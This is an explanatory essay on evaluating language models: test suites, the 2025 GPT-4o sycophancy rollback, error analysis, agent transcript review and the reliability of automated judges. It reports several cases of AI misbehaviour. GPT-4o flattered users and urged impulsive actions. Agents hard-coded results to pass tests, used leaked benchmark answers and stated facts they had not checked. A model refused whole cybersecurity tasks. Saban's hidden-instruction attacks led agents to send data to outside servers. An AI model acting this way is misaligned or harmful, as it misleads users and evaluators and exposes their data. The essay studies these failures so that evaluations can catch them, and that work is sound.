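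Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom in a similar way. They gave models hidden instructions to behave oddly, for instance to flatter users or to treat objects as having moral worth, and ran 50 conversations with each altered model and each normal one. Bloom clearly separated the altered models from the normal ones for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the normal model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. Mutation testing has the same problem, because no test can detect a planted change that doesn't affect behaviour.

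In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to openly sabotage the company. A model that hid its sabotage would presumably be harder to catch.

### Failures that nobody imagined

The usual objection to test suites is that they cover only what their writers thought of, and the evidence so far supports it. Microsoft's team thought of tests that CheckList's designers had missed, and five people given the same guidelines wrote suites that produced very different failure rates. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own suite and recommend testing on real posts as well.

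Testers can reduce the problem by working from a list of capabilities. In the CheckList study, people who had the list tested more than twice as many capabilities as people who didn't. For tests about online hate, interviews brought in the experience of people who deal with it every day. Having several people write tests independently also helps, and the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how much is still missing.

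The overlap between two testers' lists can be used to estimate how many kinds of failure exist, by the same reasoning ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If one tester finds 12 kinds of failure, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain undiscovered. The estimate is probably too low, because both testers are likely to find the obvious failures and miss the same obscure ones.

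Software can also search for test questions beyond a fixed list. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of user queries that lead a model to act against a written description of how it should behave. The categories must be broad enough to come up in real use but narrow enough to cause failures reliably. A search like this may find a kind of question that no tester would have thought to include.

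These methods are much better at finding unexpected inputs than unexpected requirements. The search by Rahn and colleagues needs a written description of good behaviour, Petri's judge scores traits people have chosen, and AdaT² can test only rules the agent happens to mention. Even a million generated refund requests would not reveal the support assistant's false promises about payment dates if no test checked for them.

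## What does reading outputs by hand find that tests miss?

A person reading outputs can recognise a problem that no written requirement covers. The support manager in the earlier example noticed false promises about payment dates without planning to look for them. But a reader may only sense that something is wrong, and the people who decide on a release may then trust the tests instead, as happened at OpenAI.

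### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

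OpenAI had checked the update with offline evaluations, which are tests on stored prompts, for skills such as maths and coding and for general chat behaviour. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, it gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and how they used it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check".

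The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no release test tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good measurements because of a few people's impressions. It chose to launch, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

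OpenAI's early explanation was that several training changes had each looked helpful but together made the model more sycophantic. One of them rewarded the model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it also relied partly on such ratings, so any flattery that users liked would raise both the reward in training and the score in the test.

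### A vague warning and a missing test

The testers noticed something that no release test measured, but they may not have known what it was. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a different account. This New York Times article, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy.

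On either account, a test might have caught the problem. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test for it, even though its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

However, a test might not have stopped the launch. Steven Adler (2025), who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but asks what the tests would have shown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that these included the March version that OpenAI went back to. A test comparing the April update with the March version might have shown only a moderate increase in sycophancy. The March version had also reached users despite OpenAI's hands-on testing,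 so testers can miss the same fault or fail to stop it.

OpenAI also did not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Without that figure, nobody can say how reliable such a warning is. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) notes that models often feel strange during development and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong.

Commentators drew different lessons. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Lambert thought researchers naturally trust measurements over gut feelings, and that OpenAI had made its training more complex faster than it had improved its tests. Jessica Hullman, in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, was less sure that expert testers would solve the problem, because she doubted that their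 judgements of a model's personality are stable or show how risky an update is.

OpenAI decided to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to its testers. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests look good. But blocking a launch whenever a tester feels uneasy could stop many harmless updates. A team can instead read more outputs until someone can describe the fault well enough to count it.

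### Error analysis

Error analysis turns impressions into a list of failure types. The reader takes a sample of outputs and writes a short note about anything wrong with each one, without choosing from a fixed list. The reader then groups similar notes, names each group and counts the notes in it. This continues until further outputs add no new groups. Social scientists analyse interviews in much the same way, and call the first step open coding.

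Suppose the support manager's notes include "said the money would arrive today", "promised it by Friday" and "never asked for the booking number". The first two go in a group for false promises about payment dates, and the third starts a group for missing identity checks. Each group can later become a behavioural test.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, suggest choosing transcripts to read at random or picking ones with different lengths and scores. For agents, they recommend reading runs that ended with an error message and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. They also recommend reading extra examples of rare but serious cases, such as conversations about a mental health crisis. Counts from these targeted selections do not show how common each failure is in real use.

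*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an error analysis in which expert readers examined five multi-agent systems on 150 tasks and identified 14 types of failure. They sorted these into three groups: poor design or specification, agents working at cross purposes, and failures to check the work or to stop at the right time. An accuracy score would have recorded all of them as failed tasks.

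The stopping rule works well for common failures and badly for rare ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured this using 3,211 failed runs already labelled with 11 broad categories, divided into 26 specific types. The researchers drew random samples of different sizes, ten times for most sizes, and counted how many of the 26 types appeared in each sample.

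| Failed runs sampled | Specific types found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |

Fifty runs included examples of all 11 broad categories but missed about five of the 26 specific types. Sycophancy and misread tool outputs were among the slowest to appear. The experiment started from a finished list of types, so it shows how soon examples of known types turn up, not how soon a reader would recognise them as separate problems.

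A reader can estimate how much is still missing from the number of types seen only once. If each failed output has one type of failure, the chance that the next one will be of a new type is roughly

(types seen exactly once) / (failed outputs read)

If four types of failure have each appeared only once in 50 failed transcripts, about 8% of failures probably belong to types the reader has not yet seen. If 1% of transcripts contain a failure, the reader would have to go through about 5,000 random ones to find those 50.

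### Criteria that change during grading

Even a reader who starts with clear requirements may change them after seeing real outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this in nine people who build products with language models (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024). The participants used EvalGen, which suggests criteria and writes automated tests for them while the user marks outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then picks the tests that best match the user's marks.

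The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early chat model. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things mentioned in a tweet, describe each in a sentence and leave out hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build a set of tests for 100 outputs, thinking aloud as they worked.

Five of the nine people wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two people had required every item in an answer to be a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most items were. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People work out the criteria they need for grading by grading outputs.

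The rule about hashtags shows how a test written too early can go wrong. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave out Nike, while another accepted "Nike" without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both participants the same test, which checked the answer for a hash sign. The test matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. More grading would not have fixed this, because every version of the test that EvalGen had written followed the second participant's interpretation.

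Changing a criterion can improve it or lower the standard. Someone who expected only proper nouns and later accepted outputs where "most" were proper nouns may have realised that the original rule was too strict, or may have got used to the model's mistakes. By contrast, one participant twice marked acceptable outputs as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades. A team can guard against both problems by recording why it changed a criterion and regrading the earlier outputs under the new version.

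The study involved only nine people, and the task was not from their own work. The participants might have settled on firm criteria with more time, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria depended on what the model produced, so a new model or prompt could change them again. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they see more students' mistakes.

A criterion such as a refund limit doesn't have to change in this way, because it comes from company policy and a team can write a test for it before seeing any outputs. For qualities such as clarity or tone, the team should read a sample first, and read again when it changes the model. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

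In a separate experiment, Shankar and colleagues compared tests based on criteria that people had chosen with tests from a fully automatic system. The first task was to write product descriptions for an online shop, and the researchers judged 49 of 100 descriptions to be bad. The four tests based on human choices caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while the nine automatic tests caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On the second task, which used transcripts of medical calls, both sets caught only a third of the bad outputs. Having people choose the criteria helped on one of the two tasks, but neither set of tests could have replaced reading the outputs by hand.

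### What transcripts show about agents

An agent's score usually depends only on how the task ended, but the transcript also shows what the agent did during the task. In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* described a review of 6,390 transcripts from nine models. Each model attempted each of 71 cybersecurity challenges ten times. In these challenges, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag.

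Researchers first read a sample of failed attempts from ten of the challenges. One model, labelled B4, often refused to take part, and used the tool for submitting flags to send its refusals. Other models gave up partway and asked the user for help or declared the task impossible.

The researchers then used software to measure how common this was. About 30% of B4's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". So the model had not tried to solve the challenge in at least 30% of its attempts. The pass rate counted these refusals as failures to find the flag. This could have made B4 look much less capable than it was, which is a dangerous mistake when assessing whether a model could help with cyberattacks.

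Dubois and colleagues found refusals in a similar way. After a model did unexpectedly badly on another set of security challenges, they read its low-scoring transcripts and found that it sometimes declined important steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed others, because models refused in many different ways. They also mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Its error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested, and researchers noticed this only later.

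In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison of agents, with nine models, nine benchmarks and 21,730 runs. Rather than read every transcript, they used a language model to search 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks for behaviours they had described, and refined the descriptions as they went. People then checked samples of the flagged transcripts and confirmed the behaviour in 87% to 100% of those they checked, depending on the benchmark.

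Some findings concerned how agents got their answers. On a benchmark of web research tasks, agents came across the benchmark's answers online in eight cases, though in some of these they chose not to use them. On two other benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Of the web research runs that counted as successful, 45% broke an instruction about how to answer. One agent, for example, stated that a bar had wheelchair access without checking any source.

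Agents handling airline bookings made costly mistakes that count the same as any other failure in an accuracy score. One refunded $200 when the correct amount was $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method, although the customer's budget was $1,000.

Other problems were in the tests themselves. On three of the benchmarks, between 40% and 56% of failed runs hit an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of those agents might have succeeded without it, but Kapoor and colleagues could not rule out that they would have failed later for another reason. The worked examples supplied with the airline benchmark's official agent also included real test questions. The researchers discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on runs with that agent, and discarded its accuracy results.

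The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government agency NIST, has had similar experiences. Its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that software-assisted review of transcripts helped CAISI find and fix cases of models cheating on its tests.

Tests can catch many of these failures once someone has described them. A program can compare the card charged with the card the customer chose, or count refusals sent through the submission tool. A language model did much of the reading for the leaderboard, so the leaderboard's findings support looking at transcripts but don't show that people need to read every word.

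### The limits of human readers

Reading transcripts by hand is slow. Many of the UK AI Security Institute's transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. If they averaged that length, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 40 minutes for each and about 4,300 hours for all 6,390, which is more than two years of full-time work for a single set of tests. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others, or a few messages either side of an important moment. But a reader who skips the middle of a transcript may miss a wrong payment there. The institute has since released Transect, an open-source tool that helps people follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely.

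Readers also get tired. EvalGen had a button labelled "I'm Tired" that ended a grading session, and some users stopped after ten outputs. Three of the nine users said it was hard to keep all their criteria in mind at once. Shankar and colleagues did not measure whether grades became less accurate over time, so their study doesn't show how long a reader should work before taking a break.

People are worse than software at some kinds of checking. Five participants did not fully trust their own grades on criteria that an automated test could judge better, such as whether an answer stayed under a word limit. Judging one criterion at a time would give people less to remember, and a program can do any check that only needs counting.

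Two careful readers may also disagree. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged transcripts of agents working together. On one question, whether the agents had properly established the facts they shared, kappa was only 0.398. If the two possible answers were equally common, two of these experts would agree on about 70% of transcripts, compared with 50% if they guessed.

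Agreement can be much higher when the question is simpler, as it was for the short sentences in HateCheck.

When failures are rare, the plain percentage of agreement between readers can be very misleading. If two readers each flag 5% of outputs at random, they will still agree on 90.5% of all outputs (0.95² + 0.05²), because both leave most outputs unflagged. Their kappa is zero, since their flags carry no information about the outputs. A better measure of whether readers can spot a rare failure is how often they agree on the outputs that at least one of them flagged.

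Dubois and colleagues recommend using several readers for subjective questions such as tone, and examining their disagreements to find unclear criteria. Readers should see the outputs in random order, without knowing what result the researchers expect. For a factual question, such as whether a payment went through, one careful reader may be enough, though a second can catch lapses of attention.

Small samples cause a different kind of error. A reader who sees two striking failures in a row may think they are typical. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people abandoned potentially good prompts after a single failure. A small sample with no failures can also give false reassurance, as the rule of three shows. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledged that its manual review had no fixed procedure for sampling or taking notes, so the review alone could not show how common each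 problem was.

Some outputs are too long or specialised for an ordinary reader to judge. A support manager can recognise a false promise about a refund but probably can't tell whether a change to the payment software is secure. Experts can, but they are expensive and few. Length is a problem even for experts, who can confirm a failure such as a wrong payment from a few lines but have to read the entire transcript to rule one out. Kapoor and colleagues checked whether flagged transcripts really contained the behaviour, but did not measure how many cases the software had missed, because the transcripts were so long and complex.

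## How far can an automated grader replace a human reader?

A person can count a grader's false alarms by checking the outputs it flagged. The failures it missed are harder to count because they are among the outputs nobody read. A team needs both numbers before it lets a grader replace human readers, and both depend heavily on the kind of grader.

### Four kinds of grader

The strictest kind of automated grader compares an output with a stored answer and accepts only an exact match. It takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time, but it works only if there is one right answer and one way to write it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with exact matching in CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. One task asks for the colour of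 a line in a graph, and the stored answer is "blue", so an agent that answers "light blue" fails. Other tasks don't say how many digits to give, so a correct number can fail too.

A rule accepts any output that meets a stated condition, such as a refund of no more than 100 or a reply under 200 words. It allows more variety but checks only that condition.

A grader can also run code that a model has written and test whether it works. Two programs that look nothing alike can both pass, so this method suits tasks with many good solutions.

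A language-model judge reads the output and applies written instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that researchers turned to judges for testing chatbots because most of its questions were open-ended and had no reference answer, which would have made a rule-based program extremely difficult to write. A judge can score a single answer or pick the better of two. Single scores may miss small differences and are likely to shift if a team changes the judge model. Comparing pairs is steadier but takes more work, since 10 models make 45 pairs and 100 models make 4,950.

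Some newer judges carry out explicit checks before reaching a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys this approach. Such a judge could look up a booking in an airline's database.

Exact matching leaves the least room for interpretation and a judge leaves the most, so it makes sense to use a judge only where no stricter method works. When Saban collected results for his groups of tasks, he used programs to check numbers, multiple-choice answers, code and formatting rules, and a judge to grade only the open-ended items.

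### Code tests that reject correct work

Even when a grader runs the code, its tests can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified was long the standard benchmark for AI programmers. Its 500 tasks come from real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests then check whether the change is correct.

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers still found serious flaws in 59.4% of the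 audited tasks.

In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description did not mention, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the model covered only one. A further 5.1% had other faults.

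OpenAI chose these tasks because a model struggled with them, so the share of flawed tasks among the other 362 is probably lower. Even if all 362 were sound, 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, would be flawed, and a model that solved every sound task and no flawed one would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left little room for real progress to raise it further.

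GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from a later version of the software. A model could therefore fail a task because the test was bad, or pass because it had memorised what the test required.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were so easy that an incomplete solution could pass. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, named it in only 4.1%. The best models had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken,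 a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

In both audits, experts had to read the tests closely to find the faults. Checking the tests is still far less work than reading every output, because a team can reuse a repaired test on any number of models.

### False alarms when failures are rare

A grader that makes few mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of a support assistant's replies contain a false promise, and a grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. If 10,000 replies include 100 failures, the grader flags 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 acceptable replies, which is 495. It therefore flags 575 replies, or 5.75% of the total, and only 80 of those flags, about 14%, are correct.

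The same grader's flags are much more reliable when failures are common. If 20% of replies were bad, 80% of its flags would be correct. If only one reply in 1,000 were bad, fewer than 2% would be. A team that validates a grader on a set where half the replies are failures will therefore greatly overestimate how reliable its flags will be in real use, where failures are rare.

Even the grader for which only 14% of flags are real failures helps someone looking for failures. A person who read the 575 flagged replies would find 80 of the 100 failures, compared with about six in 575 random replies. But the flagged rate is a very bad estimate of how often the assistant fails, since it is nearly six times the true rate.

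### Correcting the measured rate

If a team knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the flagged rate. The grader flags some real failures and some acceptable outputs:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 / 0.75, or 1%. The formula corrects the total but does not show which flags are wrong.

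Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. They get the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of outputs that both people and the judge have graded.

Both figures are only estimates, so the corrected rate is less certain than the flagged rate seems to be. Write r for the true failure rate, f for the flagged rate, and s and c for the sensitivity and specificity. If the grader has judged n outputs, and the calibration set has m₁ failures and m₀ acceptable outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is about

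[f(1 − f)/n + r²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − r)²c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)²

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Running the grader on more outputs takes little effort and makes the term with n very small. The other two terms shrink only if people label more outputs. Dividing by (s + c − 1)² makes the margin much wider for a poor grader. If s + c equals 1, the grader flags failures no more often than acceptable outputs, and the formula can't be used.

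In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge catches 70% of wrong answers and accepts 90% of right ones. If it accepts 30% of all answers, a team needs about 200 human labels, split evenly between right and wrong answers, to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points, however many answers the judge grades. In simulations with 200 labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at a few accuracy levels.

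They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' replies. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes for calibration. The correction removed most of the bias in the estimated win rates of six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

### The correction for rare failures

For a rare failure, (1 − r)² is close to 1 and r² is close to zero, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. Suppose the calibration set for the support assistant has 200 acceptable replies. The corrected rate of 1% then has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 5%.

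Narrowing the margin to half a point would take human labels on about 12,700 acceptable replies, even if the team knew the sensitivity exactly and ran the grader on unlimited replies. Without a grader, people could reach the same precision by reading about 1,500 random replies. For a failure this rare, skipping the grader would be better than using it this way.

There is a better way to use it. If people read every flagged reply and throw out the false alarms, the specificity no longer matters, and the estimate becomes

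true rate = confirmed rate / sensitivity

In the example, people read 575 of the 10,000 replies and confirm 80 failures, which is 0.8% of the total. Dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 0.80 gives an estimated failure rate of 1%, with a margin of only about 0.2 percentage points if the sensitivity is known. This relies on readers recognising failures, which they don't always do. It also relies on a good estimate of the sensitivity, which the team can get only from a collection of known failures.

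### Judges compared with people

Some automated judges agree with people very closely. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,225 data-analysis requests, each with a reference answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged whether the agent's answer agreed with the reference. Its instructions were very specific. For example, it had to treat 25.76 and 25.7600 as the same number but reject 0.12 if the reference answer was 0.125.

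Three people then graded 450 answers between them, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 419 (93%, kappa = 0.86). They rejected 22 of the 229 answers the judge accepted, and accepted nine of the 221 it rejected. These two kinds of error partly cancel in an average. The five agents' mean score was about 41%, and adjusting for the judge's errors would lower it only to about 39.5%. But nearly one in ten of the answers the judge accepted was wrong, which matters to anyone using a particular answer.

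The judge that Broadwater and Broadwater used to find unsafe responses had a harder task because it had no reference answer. It agreed with one person on 80% of 200 responses, a kappa of only 0.598. The judge flagged 90 responses, 73 of which the person considered unsafe, and missed another 23 that the person considered unsafe. Its sensitivity was therefore 76% and its specificity 84%.

The judge and the person agreed less often on finer distinctions. On a three-grade scale, they gave the same grade to only 49% of the responses. The judge's label for responses that did not properly refuse a harmful request was supposed to correspond to the middle grade. Of the 77 responses with this label, the person gave three the middle grade, 57 the worst and 17 the best. Broadwater and Broadwater therefore used the judge only to decide whether a response was unsafe, not how bad it was.

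Agreement between two automated graders is even weaker evidence, since both can have the same blind spots. In another experiment, Broadwater and Broadwater graded the same responses in two ways, and the verdicts matched 98.8% of the time. But kappa was only 0.387 because unsafe responses were very rare.

A judge may also lack the facts it needs. Saban gave agents programming tasks containing a hidden instruction to send data to an outside server. A judge decided from the transcripts whether the attack had succeeded, while the test environment recorded whether the agent had run a network command. The table shows the results for two of the attack types.

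| Attack type and model | Runs | Successful according to the judge | Network command actually run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting workload, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 100% | 0% |
| Distracting workload, GPT-5.4 | 90 | 73% | 0% |
| Distracting workload, GPT-5.4-mini | 90 | 96% | 0% |
| Split into steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0% | 30% |
| Split into steps, GPT-5.4 | 90 | 77% | 92% |
| Split into steps, GPT-5.4-mini | 90 | 96% | 98% |

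In the first attack type, the agents only described the harmful steps or wrote them out as a dry run, but the judge counted this as carrying them out. Someone who trusted the judge would have concluded that all three models were extremely vulnerable to an attack that never worked. In the second type, the judge missed every run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a network command. For these attacks, the environment's own record is a better way to tell whether the attack succeeded.

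### Error rates that change between models

The correction formula still works if the failure rate changes, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that this isn't true of some other methods. Prediction-powered inference, for example, measures the average gap between human and grader scores on the calibration set and adds it to the grader's average score on new outputs. This gap usually depends on the failure rate, so the result is biased if that rate differs between the two sets.

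No such correction works if the grader's error rates change. Suppose the support team switches to a new model that writes longer replies, and the grader now wrongly flags 7% of acceptable replies instead of 5%. The true failure rate is still 1%, but the flagged rate rises to 7.7%. With the old specificity, the formula gives a failure rate of 3.6%, so the team would wrongly think that failures had more than tripled.

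Saban's results show how large such changes can be. His judge greatly overstated the success of one type of attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and missed every success of the other. Correcting the judge's results for one type with the sensitivity and specificity measured on the other would make them less accurate.

The same thing can happen when the calibration outputs are not typical. Broadwater and Broadwater's judge had a specificity of 84% on the 200 checked responses, so it should flag at least 16% of responses even if all of them are safe. In the main experiment, it flagged only about 7.5% of Qwen's responses. The formula then gives a failure rate of about −14%, which is impossible. The judge had flagged 45% of the checked responses, so they contained a far higher share of difficult cases than the full set. The measured error rates fairly describe the judge on those 200 responses, but we can't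 use them to correct the overall rate.

A team can reduce the problem by measuring the grader's errors separately for different kinds of output. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the rates for short and long responses separately, then combining them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a similar extension for judges that perform unevenly. But each group needs its own human labels, and so does each new model if its outputs differ much from those of earlier models.

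### How much human labelling a judge can save

Calibration takes human labels, which a team could instead use to grade the model directly. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings they found in practice were smaller.

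Suppose a model gets 90% of answers right, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. At best, the judge catches every wrong answer, and all its mistakes are false alarms. People can then trust the answers it accepts, but it flags 20% of all answers, and only half of those are wrong.

If judge verdicts are free, the best method needs 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as human grading alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In this example, ρ² is 0.44, so a team that would have needed 1,000 labels still needs about 560. If some of the judge's mistakes are missed failures instead of false alarms, the saving is smaller. This limit on the saving matters most for the newest models, because they may be better than any available judge.

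Lee and colleagues examined the same choice as Dorner and colleagues, but for their own correction. They asked when a fixed number of human labels gives a more precise result if a team uses them to calibrate a judge rather than to estimate the failure rate directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, calibration helps only when both are at least about 85% and the failure rate is not too close to zero or 100%. When both are 90%, the failure rate must be between about 17% and 83%. For a failure rate of 1%, both would have to be above 99%.

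None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. Part of the difficulty comes from the correction, which ignores how common failures were in the calibration set. This protects the correction when that rate changes but loses useful information when it doesn't.

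Dorner and colleagues' limit does not apply if the judge has information that the tested model lacked. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only 32% of the answers right when it took the test as an agent, but it agreed with people 93% of the time when it judged answers using the reference answers. Comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than working out the answer. Someone still has to produce the references, but the same ones work for every model that takes the test. Tests that run code have the same advantage.

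The limit also applies only to how precisely a team can estimate a rate. A judge that saves few labels when estimating a rate may still save a lot of reading when the goal is to find failures, because people can focus on the outputs it flags.

### Scanners for agent transcripts

Mohl and colleagues tested how well language models do this kind of search. They built four scanners, graders that read agents' transcripts, to look for flaws in the benchmark rather than mistakes by the agent. One looked for cases where the agent could find the correct answer without doing the task, and another for broken tools or software. The other two looked for unclear instructions about answer format and for answers that were easy to guess.

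Each scanner ran on two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and rated every transcript from 0 to 3. A rating of at least 2 counted as a flag. The researchers improved the instructions on one set of transcripts, then tested the scanners on another set without changing the instructions further.

The researchers aimed to pick 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark for each scanner, because a purely random sample would have contained very few real flaws. People reviewed 742 transcripts, and the researchers weighted the results to correct for picking so many flagged ones. The table shows the sensitivity, specificity and share of flags that were real.

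| Flaw | Real cases reviewed | GPT-5.4: sensitivity | GPT-5.4: specificity | GPT-5.4: real flags | Sonnet 4.6: sensitivity | Sonnet 4.6: specificity | Sonnet 4.6: real flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer available to the agent | 62 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 39% | 0.42 | 0.95 | 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 37% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 31% |
| Answer easy to guess | 19 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 62% | 0.44 | 0.94 | 69% |
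| Broken tools | 10 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 16% | 0.17 | 0.92 | 12% |

The scanners' sensitivity ranged from 0.17 to 0.93, so no single figure describes how good they were. GPT-5.4's scanner for broken tools caught about three quarters of the real cases and correctly left 89% of the other transcripts unflagged, but 84% of its flags were false alarms.

Many false alarms came from misinterpreting a benchmark's design. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves out some software so that the agent has to install it, and GPT-5.4 often flagged the missing software as a broken tool. On a customer-service benchmark where the agent exchanges messages with a simulated customer, GPT-5.4 flagged ordinary information in these messages as leaked answers. Sonnet 4.6 did not make these mistakes, given the same instructions. Running the same scanner again would probably repeat such errors, but adding a sentence about the benchmark's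 design to the instructions might prevent them.

A team can combine the two models by flagging an answer when either model flags it. For answers available to the agent, this raised the sensitivity to 0.75 but lowered the specificity to 0.80. This is reasonable if people check every flag and have time for the extra ones.

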